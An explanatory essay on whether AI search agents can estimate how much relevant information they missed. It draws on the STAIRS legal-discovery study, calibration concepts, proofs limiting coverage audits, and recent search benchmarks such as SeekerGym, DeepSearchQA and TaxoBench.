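# Can AI agents estimate how much relevant information they have missed?

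## What completeness means and how it is measured

A search for everything on a topic usually finds only part of what exists. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies searching, have measured that part for decades, mostly for people such as lawyers who need to find nearly everything. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that issue searches, read the results and choose their next step. These agents often write a report for someone who did none of the reading and has no list of what the agent missed. The question here is whether an agent can estimate how much it missed and accurately state how uncertain that estimate is.

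The best-known evidence that searchers misjudge completeness comes from a lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate suit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into queries. The lawyer who had made the request graded each retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, then either asked for more searching or stated in writing that the search was satisfactory. The lawyers considered a search satisfactory if it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, a threshold they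 had chosen as the least they needed to defend the case.

Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents. Individual results ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only the best search reached the lawyers' own threshold.

The four searchers also had an advantage, because they had already seen the documents they were looking for. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a retrospective on the study, explains that they had spent a year selecting the documents for the collection.

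### Counting what nobody found

Calculating a figure like 20% requires knowing the total number of relevant documents, including those the search missed. Reading all 40,000 documents for every request was impractical. A typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, so a random sample of 400 would contain only one or two, including any the lawyers already had. The evaluators sampled the whole collection as a control and found no missed documents.

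They instead searched for documents that matched only part of the original query. Suppose the lawyers had accepted the documents containing all four terms A, B, C and D. The evaluators formed the set of documents with A, B and C but not D, then the set with A, B and D but not C, and so on for every combination that keeps at least one term and drops at least one. Four terms give 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such sets. The sets do not overlap with each other or with the documents already retrieved, so nobody reads the same document twice. The evaluators also added synonyms to the terms and repeated the process.

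They drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyers, who graded them without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The share of relevant documents in a sample gives an estimate for the whole set. If 5 documents in a sample of 100 were relevant, for instance, a set of 1,000 would hold about 50 that the search had missed.

The total left out relevant documents outside the sampled sets, so 20% is an upper limit. Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed. If they found exactly half, a search scored at 20% had found only about 11% of the relevant documents.

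The completeness score therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator looks for missed documents, as well as on the search itself. Blair points out that an evaluator who makes little effort will count too few relevant documents in total, which makes the score too high. IBM claimed 80% to 90% for STAIRS based on internal studies, but a figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluators looked for missed documents.

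### Why an omission is silent

On average, 79% of the documents in a retrieved set were relevant. This share is called precision, and a user can calculate it from the retrieved set alone. In nine of the forty searches, precision was 100% because the lawyer judged every retrieved document relevant, yet those searches had found only between 2.8% and 18.9% of all the relevant documents.

An omission is harder for a reader to catch than a false statement, because it leaves nothing in the report to check. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how completely agents search, calls such failures silent. It gives the example of a research agent that never finds the conflicting studies and so concludes that scientists agree. That conclusion is wrong even if every study in the agent's report is real and correctly summarised.

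The legal documents show how this can happen even when people search carefully. One of the requests concerned an accident, and the queries used that word. When the evaluators looked for missed documents, they found that writers described the event differently. People who were critical of it wrote "accident", while those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". Some letters referred to the event only as the subject of an earlier letter. A search for "accident" therefore tends to find the critics' documents and miss the others, so a lawyer could read every result carefully and still learn only one side's account.

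It was also unclear where the missing material ended. Blair and Maron followed one topic, "trap correction", through the collection and found that other documents called it the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and documents about tests in another city called it the "air truck". The evaluators searched for more than 40 hours and stopped because they ran out of time.

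### Forty papers

Suppose a user asks an agent for all the papers on some topic, and the agent returns 40, all relevant. Precision, the share of returned papers that are relevant, is 40/40, or 100%.

The *relevant set* is everything relevant to the task under a stated standard, whether or not anyone has found it. The *completeness ratio*, called recall in most of the literature, is the share of the relevant set that the search has found. Suppose an agent has found 40 relevant papers. If 50 exist, its completeness ratio is 80%. If 200 exist, the same 40 papers give a ratio of 20%. With a completeness ratio of *c*, the number still missing is 40 × (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is 10 papers at 80% and 160 at 20%.

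The words "a stated standard" matter, because a different standard gives a different ratio for the same search. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, rescored the STAIRS searches under three standards, using the lawyers' own grades:

| Documents counted as relevant | Completeness ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory and marginal | 20.0% | 79.0% |
| Vital and satisfactory | 25.3% | 56.6% |
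| Vital only | 48.2% | 18.2% |

An agent's claim to have found "half of the relevant papers" means little unless it is clear which papers count as relevant. People disagree about this. *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (Salton, 1986) quotes an estimate that two scientists judging the same documents against the same question may agree on no more than 60% of them.

A *completeness estimate* is a stated guess at the completeness ratio, made without seeing the relevant set. If the agent with 40 papers estimates its completeness at 70%, this implies that about 57 relevant papers exist and 17 are missing. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so a range is better. A *prediction interval* is a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of cases, such as 90%. For this agent, an interval of 60% to 90% completeness would mean that between 4 and 27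 papers are missing.

Estimates are *calibrated* when their stated uncertainty matches how often they turn out right. If an agent gives a 90% interval for each of a thousand searches, about 900 of those intervals should contain the true ratio. One search cannot settle whether an agent is calibrated. Even if the true ratio falls far outside an agent's range of 60% to 90%, the agent may be calibrated, because 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. The lawyers were clearly not calibrated, since they put their completeness above 75% on forty occasions and were right at most once.

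### Found, known and enough

People easily confuse three separate questions: how much of the relevant information a searcher has found, how well the searcher knows how much it has found, and whether that amount is enough. An agent may have found only 20% of the relevant papers but correctly report that it has between 15% and 25%, which makes its search poor but its estimate good. Another may have found 80% but report 30%, leading its user to look for papers that mostly do not exist.

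The lawyers' search was poor, and they misjudged how complete it was. Mistaking precision for completeness may have contributed to that misjudgment, but when Blair checked, it did not account for the whole error. Lawyers who made that mistake would have stopped as soon as a first batch was more than 75% relevant. On several requests, they asked for further searching even though the first batch was above that level, in some cases at 100%. On others, precision fell steeply as the search went on, and they still accepted the results. Requests that the lawyers accepted without revision did have higher precision, 85% against 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

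A better candidate, to my reading of the record an incomplete one, is sheer plenty.

In 1960 the information scientist Don Swanson described a "fallacy of abundance", in which finding a great deal on a subject "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". Blair thinks the lawyers made this mistake. They sometimes remembered relevant documents that they had not found. They would then keep searching, but they always finished believing they had reached their target of 75%.

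A search is *sufficient* when it has found the evidence needed to answer a question or make a decision. How much evidence that takes depends on the purpose. A user needs only one paper to show that a study has reported a certain side effect, but needs nearly all the relevant papers to claim that no study has.

Salton made this point against the STAIRS study. He thought 20% completeness at high precision was typical of working systems and perhaps entirely suitable for researchers or students, though he granted that the lawyers in the study needed more. Finding more of the relevant items also requires more reading. He cited an evaluation of Medlars, the search service of the US National Library of Medicine, in which high-precision searches returned 40 to 50 items and found 19% of all the relevant ones. Finding 89% meant returning 500 to 600 items, of which about 135 were relevant.

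The size of the relevant set may hardly matter for some tasks. In *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) had a language model answer questions from the top-ranked documents of a search, then score each answer from 1 to 5 against one written from all the relevant documents. They compared these scores with several measures of search quality. One measure that ignores the size of the relevant set tracked the scores about as well as a standard measure that uses it, doing better on some datasets and worse on others. But each question had only 2 to 15 relevant documents, so the finding is weak evidence about searches with 200 relevant papers.

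The lawyers had a standard of sufficiency as well as one of completeness. To prepare for trial, they required all of the vital documents. They fell short of this, as Blair found that they had 48.2% of them, give or take 14.8 points. That figure excludes 13 requests for which no vital document was found. If the collection held at least one for each of those requests, the figure drops to 32.6%. Yet the suit never went to trial. It had settled by the time of the study, and Blair reports that one reason was that the defence had persuaded the other side that the defence had better command of the documents.

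### Right on average, useless in the case at hand

Suppose an agent searches two topics and finds 40 papers on each. The first topic has 50 relevant papers and the second has 200. The agent estimates that each search is 50% complete. The true figures are 80% and 20%, which average 50%, so the agent is right on average but off by 30 percentage points on each topic. Its estimates imply that each search missed 40 papers, but the first missed 10 and the second missed 160. A user who relied on these estimates would keep searching for papers that don't exist on the first topic and stop far too early on the second.

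Intervals can fail in the same way. An agent that knew only the overall results of the STAIRS study could give the range "4% to 50%" for every one of the forty searches. That range, chosen in hindsight, contains the true figure for 38 of them, so the agent would not be overconfident. But the range doesn't distinguish the search that found 4.1% of the relevant papers from the two that found 50%. A user with 40 relevant papers would learn only that between 40 and 960 are missing.

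To be useful, an estimate has to be higher when the search has found most of the relevant items than when it has not, and its range has to be narrow enough to affect what the user does next. Counting how often the ranges contain the true value tests neither property. An evaluation also has to check how wide the ranges are and whether searches with higher estimates found a larger share of the relevant items.

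## Why judging coverage differs from checking an answer

Researchers have several methods for measuring how much confidence a language model's answer deserves, but these methods cannot be applied directly to the completeness of a search. Each one evaluates something the model has written or retrieved, and an agent that has found 40 papers has neither written nor retrieved the ones it missed.

### Scoring an answer

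Suppose someone asks a model for the active ingredient in the headache drug Tylenol, and it answers "acetaminophen". The simplest way to measure confidence is to show the model its answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. This method, called *stated confidence*, works with any model that returns text. However, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to give high, round numbers. A related method is to ask the model whether the answer is true or false and use the probability it assigns to the word "True".

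Another method calculates confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in its answer as it writes them. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean. For an answer of *m* tokens with probabilities ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, the confidence is (ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₘ)^(1/*m*). Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a confidence of 0.88.

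One can also ask a model the same question 20 times and count how often each answer appears. If 18 of the answers are "acetaminophen", the model's confidence in that answer is 18/20, or 0.9. Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so a refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers that imply one another, then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

Finally, one can check the answer against its source. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for each step of an agent's reasoning. A second model splits the step into factual claims and looks for a passage in the retrieved documents that supports each one. The step counts as grounded only if every claim has support.

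Lin and colleagues observe that stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement all assume one input, one output and a label marking the output as correct or incorrect. The source check assumes there is a claim to look up.

### The forty-first paper

Suppose the agent with 40 papers never retrieved a forty-first, which contradicts the rest. Its report says that the studies agree.

Suppose an agent writes a report from 40 papers, claims that studies generally agree, and misses a study that contradicts the others. If a user asks how confident it is in the report, the agent can reread the report and the 40 papers, but the missing study isn't mentioned in either. Token probabilities don't help, because they exist only for the words the agent wrote. If the agent writes the report 20 times from the same papers, all 20 versions may agree because they all lack the same study. A source check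 finds support for each sentence about an individual study. It might flag the claim of general agreement as too broad, but it could not identify the study that refutes it.

Methods for longer texts have the same limitation. The baselines in *SeSE* (2025) split a text into claims and score each one, so a finding that the text omits gets no score. Asking the agent for its confidence more often does not help by itself either. In *DualStake* (2026), a research agent states its confidence after every retrieval and again after its answer, but the last two statements rest on the same accumulated evidence.

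Running the search again might turn up the forty-first paper. But that would be new evidence from outside the first search, and how much we can learn from it about the total number of relevant papers depends on how the two searches are related.

A user could also ask about completeness in a question with a single answer, such as "What share of the relevant papers have you found?" If the agent replies "80%", one can measure its confidence in that reply with any method that scores a model's output. But nobody can check whether the reply is correct, because nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Twenty identical replies would show that the agent is consistent, but they could all be wrong.

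Agreement can even be misleading when a question has several correct answers, as is normal in a search for everything relevant. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares the Tylenol question with a request to name any over-the-counter headache drug. Again 18 of 20 answers are correct, but 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen, so the confidence in acetaminophen falls from 0.9 to 0.3 although it is still correct.

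They found the same pattern on a test of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while confidence based on agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Adding up the probabilities of several likely answers largely corrected this mismatch. But the questions ask for only one correct answer, so even the corrected score doesn't measure how many correct answers a model would leave out.

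### Two worlds with the same evidence

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no method of judging coverage from the retrieved items alone can provide a guarantee without assumptions about which items are relevant.

In their setting, a filter passes some items in a collection to a reviewer and leaves out the rest, which form the *excluded pool*. The filter could be a list of keywords, a trained classifier or an agent. The *missed share* is the share of the whole collection that is relevant but was left out by the filter. The reviewer judges only items that the filter passed, and a procedure then calculates an upper bound on the missed share. The procedure may use those judgments and the text of every item in the collection, judged or not, in any way, but its bound must hold with a stated probability, such as 95%,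 whichever items are relevant.

Suppose that a collection has 1,000 documents and an agent passes 100, of which the reviewer finds 80 relevant. Compare two worlds. In the first, none of the 900 excluded documents is relevant, so the agent has missed nothing. In the second, all 900 are relevant. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The procedure receives the same input in both worlds: the same 1,000 texts, the same choice of 100 and the same 80 favourable judgments.
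2. It therefore returns the same bound in both. If it uses random numbers, it returns each possible bound with the same probability in both.
3. In the second world, the missed share is 900/1,000, or 90%. For the bound to hold there 95% of the time, the procedure must return at least 90% in 95% of cases.
4. By step 2, it must also return at least 90% in 95% of cases in the first world, where the agent has missed nothing.

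A bound of 90% is worthless, because we know without judging any documents that the agent missed at most 900 of the 1,000. In general, if the excluded pool is a share *p*₀ of the collection and the bound *T* must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, then *T* ≥ *p*₀ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof holds for any amount of computing power, so a more capable model faces the same restriction. Having the text of the excluded documents doesn't help either, because without assumptions, nothing connects what a document says to whether it is relevant. Only judgments on items from the excluded pool can tighten the bound, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculate how many judgments are needed.

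They apply the result to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component selects passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The model may ignore or contradict a passage it was given, and checking the answer against its sources can catch a contradiction. If the search component never returned the passage, this check can't compare the answer with it.

### How wide the range is

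Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, express the same limit as a range for the completeness ratio. Let *a* be the share of the collection that the agents pass, *p* the share of passed items that are relevant, and *H* the missed share. The relevant items found make up a share *ap* of the collection, so

completeness ratio = *ap* / (*ap* + *H*).

The reviewer's judgments determine *ap* but not *H*. *H* could be anything from 0 to the size of the excluded pool, 1 − *a*, so the completeness ratio lies between *ap*/(*ap* + 1 − *a*) and 1.

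For the agent that passed 100 of 1,000 documents, *a* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.8. It found 80 relevant documents and left 900 unjudged, so its completeness ratio is between 8% (80/980) and 100%. The judgments are equally consistent with 20 relevant documents among the 900, which would make the ratio 80%, and with 320, which would make it 20%.

Chang and Zhang call this range tight, meaning that it includes every value that fits the evidence and no others. The width does not come from a small sample. It would be the same if the reviewer judged a million passed documents without error, as long as *a* and *p* stayed the same. Better precision barely helps, as these calculations for a collection of 1,000 documents show:

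| Documents passed and judged | Relevant among them | Lowest possible completeness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80/980 = 8% |
| 100 | 100 | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| 500 | 80 | 80/580 = 14% |
| 900 | 80 | 80/180 = 44% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 80/80 = 100% |

The lower end rises substantially only when the reviewer has judged most of the collection, which a research agent can rarely do. If the agent's 40 relevant papers come from an index of a million and it judges no others, the lower end is 40/1,000,000, or 0.004%.

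Chang and Zhang identify this difficulty as a case of the *selective labels problem*, which also arises outside searching when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, so its records cannot show how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In such cases the data can narrow a quantity to a range, but more data of the same kind cannot narrow it further. Economists call this *partial identification*. Chang and Zhang also examine what agreement or overlap among several agents can add, and find that overlap can lower the upper end of the range under an assumption about how the agents' finds are related.

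### What prior knowledge can supply

These results do not settle whether agents can estimate what they have missed, because they require a bound that holds for every possible pattern of relevance, including absurd ones. In the second world of the proof, all 900 excluded documents are relevant, even if their contents have no apparent connection to the topic. Any sensible agent would consider that world extremely unlikely.

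An agent can make an informed guess if it may treat some worlds as more likely than others. Suppose it has found 40 papers and knows that three in four similar topics have 50 relevant papers and one in four has 200. Suppose also that a search is equally likely to stop at 40 on either kind of topic. The agent should then assign a 75% chance to having found 80% of the relevant papers and a 25% chance to having found 20%, which gives an expected completeness ratio of 65%. Over many topics of this kind, those probabilities would be calibrated. This does not contradict the proof, because calibration concerns how often an agent is right across many searches, whereas Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a bound that is reliable for each collection separately.

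The guess is only as accurate as the assumption about similar topics. If the agent moves to a field where three in four topics have 200 relevant papers, its true average coverage falls to 35%. The 40 papers may show no sign of this change, so the agent may keep reporting 65%.

A language model may have useful assumptions about what information a topic usually includes, because it was trained on text about many topics. Articles about cars, for instance, usually cover the engine, the body, performance and production. An agent that has found plenty on the first three but nothing on production can reasonably infer that it has missed something.

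SeekerGym offers some evidence that this kind of knowledge matters. Its tasks ask an agent to find the passages of a Wikipedia article or a survey paper, starting from the abstract. When Kim and colleagues chose the Wikipedia topics, they rejected groups such as hurricane seasons, US highways and radio stations, whose articles follow nearly identical layouts, because they thought these would test "template recall rather than information seeking". They didn't measure that effect, but they did measure how much it helps to be given the layout. In one version of the test, the agent saw the article's section structure, with the word "MISSING" in place of each passage it had not yet found. All six models improved. Qwen3-235B, for example, found 57.6% of the Wikipedia passages instead of 41.0%.

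No agent has such a plan in a real search, so the gain shows how much perfect knowledge of the layout helps in finding passages. It does not show that a model can supply the plan from memory or use it to estimate completeness. Two of the six models estimated completeness better than a constant guess of the average would have, so an informed guess can contain real information. The other four did no better than the constant guess.

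Even with the right knowledge, an agent has to notice the gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested this by giving models an original document and an edited copy and asking what the copy left out. Models scored 86.2% to 99.5% on spotting insertions, depending on the type of text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Omissions were harder to detect when there were fewer of them, which suggests that gaps may be harder to notice when a search is nearly complete. Models did substantially better when placeholders marked where text was missing.

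*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a related failure in clinical notes written by AI. A model that judged each note as a whole passed notes that were missing a fact, but checking against a list of facts, one at a time, identified the omission. An agent might likewise do better by listing what a complete search should contain and checking each item than by asking itself whether anything is missing. However, the missing material in the document and clinical tests came from an existing text, whereas a searching agent would have to draw up the list from what it already knows about the topic.

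That list would be a poor basis for estimating how many items are missing. An agent may notice that it has no papers on a drug's side effects, but it cannot tell from the usual layout of a drug review whether there is one such paper or sixty. Finding one could even make the estimate worse, because the heading would then look covered. The expected material may also not exist, in which case the agent would underestimate its completeness.

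On an unfamiliar topic, the agent may have no layout to compare against, or may borrow one from a field that only looks similar. A new topic may have no settled layout. A layout learned from typical cases also cannot predict an unexpected finding. In the STAIRS collection, someone who understood engineering disputes might have expected documents about a faulty component, but would probably not have guessed that its inventor called it the "Roman circle method". The contradictory forty-first paper is a similar case. It is the paper the user most needs, but the outline shows no gap because the heading it belongs under already has 40 papers.

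### Enough evidence for one answer

An agent searching for the answer to a single question has to judge whether the documents it has already retrieved contain the answer, which is easier than estimating how much it has missed. SeekBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues that is separate from SeekerGym, measures how well agents act on this judgment. The SeekBench paper also uses the word "calibration", but applies it to the decision of when to answer, not to a stated probability or interval.

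SeekBench analyses traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, searches, results and answer. Three experts labelled 190 traces with more than 1,800 steps. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then applied the labels to 28,493 traces from seven sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.731, compared with 0.811 among the experts. All the agents were versions of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so their scores are weak evidence about stronger agents.

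Each set of search results gets one point if it is clear and another if it is sufficient. Results are unclear if they are vague or could refer to several things, such as two films with the same title. Results are sufficient if they seem to contain the answer. The total, called the *evidence state*, is 0, 1 or 2. The ideal policy is to answer when the state is 2 and keep searching otherwise.

The *calibration error* measures how far an agent departs from that policy. For each evidence state, one takes the share of turns on which the agent answered and finds its distance from the ideal, which is 1 for state 2 and 0 for the others. One then weights each distance by the share of turns spent in that state and adds them up:

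calibration error = Σₖ P(state = *k*) × |P(answer | state = *k*) − ideal(*k*)|.

Suppose a trace has four turns with states 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the agent answers on the last. It was right not to answer in states 0 and 1. It spent half its turns in state 2, where it should always answer, but answered on only one of those two turns, so its error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it had answered on the second turn, it would have spent half of its two turns in state 1 and answered there every time, for an error of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The average error was 0.329 for the untrained model and only slightly lower, at 0.309, for agents trained by reinforcement learning, although the trained agents answered prematurely much less often.

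The evidence state correlates with whether an agent answers correctly. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. The first figure is still low for evidence that supposedly contains the answer. One possible reason is that the judge compares each set of results with the search query that produced it, not with the user's original question. When a question has several parts, an agent can find a clear and sufficient result for one part and still lack evidence for the others.

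An agent could have a calibration error of zero and a completeness ratio near zero, because one clear document may be enough to answer a question that has hundreds of relevant documents. The benchmark favours questions that one clear document can answer. For example, Shao and colleagues removed "Who developed the CPU?" because a stronger model declined to answer it on the grounds that the retrieved text named several people and no single developer.

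When the answer is that no study has found something, checking it also requires judging coverage. The agent has enough evidence for that answer only if its own search is nearly complete or an earlier author has already searched thoroughly.

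## Building tests in which the true total is known

Scoring an agent's completeness estimate requires knowing how many relevant items the agent missed. Blair and Maron could only estimate that number by sampling. In more recent tests, researchers take a completed collection, such as an encyclopedia article or the papers cited in a survey, hide it from the agent, and count how much of it the agent recovers. This gives an exact total for the collection, which may differ from the total for the topic.

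### One document as the whole topic

SeekerGym treats a single document as everything there is to find. Kim and colleagues used 120 Wikipedia articles, eight from each of 15 subject groups such as mammals, baseball and video games, and 80 survey papers on machine learning, ten from each of eight areas. They split each document into passages about a paragraph long, with an average of 46 per Wikipedia article and 103 per survey. The agent sees only the topic and the abstract, and must write search queries to find the passages.

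The search tool uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool calculates the cosine similarity between the query's list and each passage's list, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It returns every passage that scores above 0.65. An agent can send 10 queries in each of 10 steps, or 100 in total.

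The threshold strongly affects SeekerGym's completeness ratio. For the article on the Maserati MC12, a sports car, one query asked for the acceleration time and curb weight. The passage on acceleration scored 0.697, a passage on body design and weight distribution scored 0.628, and one on the engine scored 0.600. At a threshold of 0.65, the agent gets only the acceleration passage. At 0.70 it would get nothing, even though the query was sensible. Kim and colleagues tried 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 with one model and chose 0.65 because 0.60 let in loosely related passages and 0.70 often left the agent with no results.

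The tool also searches only the hidden document, so every result is relevant by definition. In a real search, the agent has to recognise and reject many irrelevant results. SeekerGym tests whether an agent thinks of the right things to ask, not whether it can filter the results.

Even so, using only information that a real search would provide, the best agent on the Wikipedia set, GPT-oss-20b, retrieved 42.5% of the passages, and the best on the survey set, Gemini 2.0 Flash, retrieved 29.2%. These results appeared in 2026, but the six models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kim and colleagues picked smaller commercial models to save money. Stronger models might do considerably better.

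### How the agent keeps its notes

Before each new round of queries, the agent rereads a record of its search. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of this record. The full history contains every query with all its results, so a passage that came up five times appears five times. The deduplicated version contains each retrieved passage once and leaves out the queries. The third is the outline described earlier, with a marker at every gap. Four of the models scored as follows:

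| Model | Wikipedia, full history | Wikipedia, deduplicated | Wikipedia, outline | Surveys, full history | Surveys, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 27.5% | 41.0% | 57.6% | 11.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 24.2% | 38.5% | 52.8% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 30.2% | 42.5% | 50.8% | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.1% | 37.9% | 42.2% | 19.1% | 29.2% |

Agents do worse with the full history, even though it contains everything in the deduplicated version and the queries as well. Kim and colleagues measured how much each new query differed from the most similar earlier one. With the full history, this difference dropped sharply within the first few steps, so the agents were mostly repeating themselves. The history also grew steadily longer, and Kim and colleagues suspect that it became too long for the models to use well.

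The outline hides each section's heading until the agent has found a passage in that section, but the instructions that come with it give the total number of passages in the document. An agent with the outline could therefore work out its completeness ratio by counting. Even with the outline, the best score was only 57.6% on Wikipedia and 38.2% on surveys, so an agent can know exactly how much it is missing and still fail to find it.

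### Some documents are much harder than others

Completeness ratios depended far more on the document than on the model or the type of notes. On Wikipedia, Kim and colleagues attributed 71% of the variation in these ratios to differences between documents, 2.4% to the model and 2.0% to the type of notes. On the surveys, they attributed 63% to differences between documents.

With deduplicated notes, the six models found between 10% and 19% of the passages in biomedical articles, and between 40% and 68% in articles about cars. Some of this gap may come from the search tool, since a fixed threshold of 0.65 could be harder to reach for some kinds of writing than for others.

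Occasionally the cause was unrelated to searching. Qwen3-235B scored zero on the articles about the Chinese political leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng because its provider's content filter blocked every request.

To give a better estimate of its completeness than its average of about 40%, an agent would have to recognize whether its topic is more like cars or biomedicine.

### Lists that follow from a rule

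Some questions have a total that anyone can verify. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions by expert annotators in 17 fields, many of which ask for a complete list. One asks for every country with a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. A checker can go through the countries one by one and know when the list is complete.

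Gupta and colleagues checked the annotators' answers in three phases. Three reviewers first researched each question without seeing the answer. The checkers then compared the reviewers' results with the annotator's. Where the results differed, they decided whether the annotator was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and removed the ambiguous questions.

Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent did best in the January 2026 results, giving exactly the right set of answers to 66.1% of the questions. On another 10.3% it gave all the right answers along with some wrong ones, so it found everything on about 76%. It found only some of the right answers on about 14% and none on 10%. GPT-5 Pro was close behind, with 65.2% exactly right. The comparison covers only models released in 2025.

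None of these figures is a completeness ratio. Some of the 900 questions have only one answer, which an agent either finds or doesn't. Gupta and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and the completeness ratio *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the Gemini agent averaged 81.9% on it. But F1 treats missing answers and wrong answers alike. An agent that gives 8 of 10 existing answers with no errors has an F1 of 89%, and so does an agent that gives all 8 existing answers plus 2 wrong ones, although the second agent has missed nothing.

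Some omissions had mundane causes. One question asked for US airports whose punctuality ranking had improved. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, but it stopped there and reported that it could not open Excel files, so the user could at least see the failure.

The totals in DeepSearchQA can be wrong if a source page changes or disappears after the annotators used it, so the questions refer to dated or static sources. The reviewers could also overlook the same obscure entry as the annotator, leaving no discrepancy to reveal the error. These are still probably the most reliable totals of any test discussed here, but they depend on a clear rule for what belongs on the list. A reviewer can check World Bank figures to decide whether a country belongs, but has no similar table for deciding whether a paper on a neighbouring subject belongs in a search for "everything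 on this topic".

### The papers that experts chose

A good survey is the nearest thing to a complete list of the relevant papers on a research topic. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys about large language models. Each survey includes a diagram that sorts its literature into categories, and annotators with doctorates matched the cited papers to those categories. This gave 3,815 papers, an average of 53 per survey. An agent receives a survey's topic, searches the web, and returns a set of papers arranged into categories. Its completeness ratio is the share of that survey's matched papers that it returned.

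Zhang and colleagues tested seven commercial research agents in November and December 2025. OpenAI's agent, which runs on the model o3, found the most, at 20.9%. Google's Gemini found 15.2%, xAI's Grok 12.8%, and the other four less than 7% each. These scores were somewhat lucky, since all seven agents averaged less when Zhang and colleagues ran each one three times. The average for o3 was 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

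A retest in 2026 with newer agents raised the best completeness ratio to 25.1%:

| Agent | Tested | Papers listed per survey | Precision | Completeness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Late 2025 | 35 | 29.3% | 20.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2026 | 66 | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 94 | 13.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 171 | 8.0% | 25.1% |

The newer agents found more of the experts' papers mostly by making longer lists. On average, o3 named about 11 of the experts' 53 papers in a list of 35. Qwen3.8-Max named about 13 in a list of 171.

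Comparisons between the agents are shaky because they did not all receive the same instructions. In the first round, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao could list only papers available on arXiv, a free archive of research papers, so they lost credit for any paper the experts chose that was published elsewhere. Because of a template error, Gemini's instructions gave the topic of every survey as "LLM alignment". In the retest, the agents received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys.

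That last change addressed a real risk, because in 119 of the 504 original runs the agent had found the survey whose papers it was supposed to recover and could have copied its references. But 77 of those runs were Qwen's, and Qwen scored 4.4%, so finding the survey evidently didn't help it much.

### Never found, or found and dropped

SeekerGym counts a passage as found as soon as the search tool returns it, whereas DeepSearchQA and TaxoBench count only what appears in the agent's final answer. If a paper is missing from that answer, the agent may never have come across it, or may have read it and left it out.

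In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of omission. They started with 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps outwards, building a tree of connected facts from each one. From these trees they made 144 research questions with 44,102 facts to look for, about 306 per question. For a question on the origins of roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games, one fact is that the game *Rogue* became popular partly because it came with the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Agents see only the question. A language model then checks their reports for each fact, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers.

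Each report receives a breadth score, for how well it covers the ten main directions of its question, and a depth score, for how far it follows chains of related facts. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two. None of these scores is a simple share of the facts found. Among 16 agents tested in 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, 57.0%.

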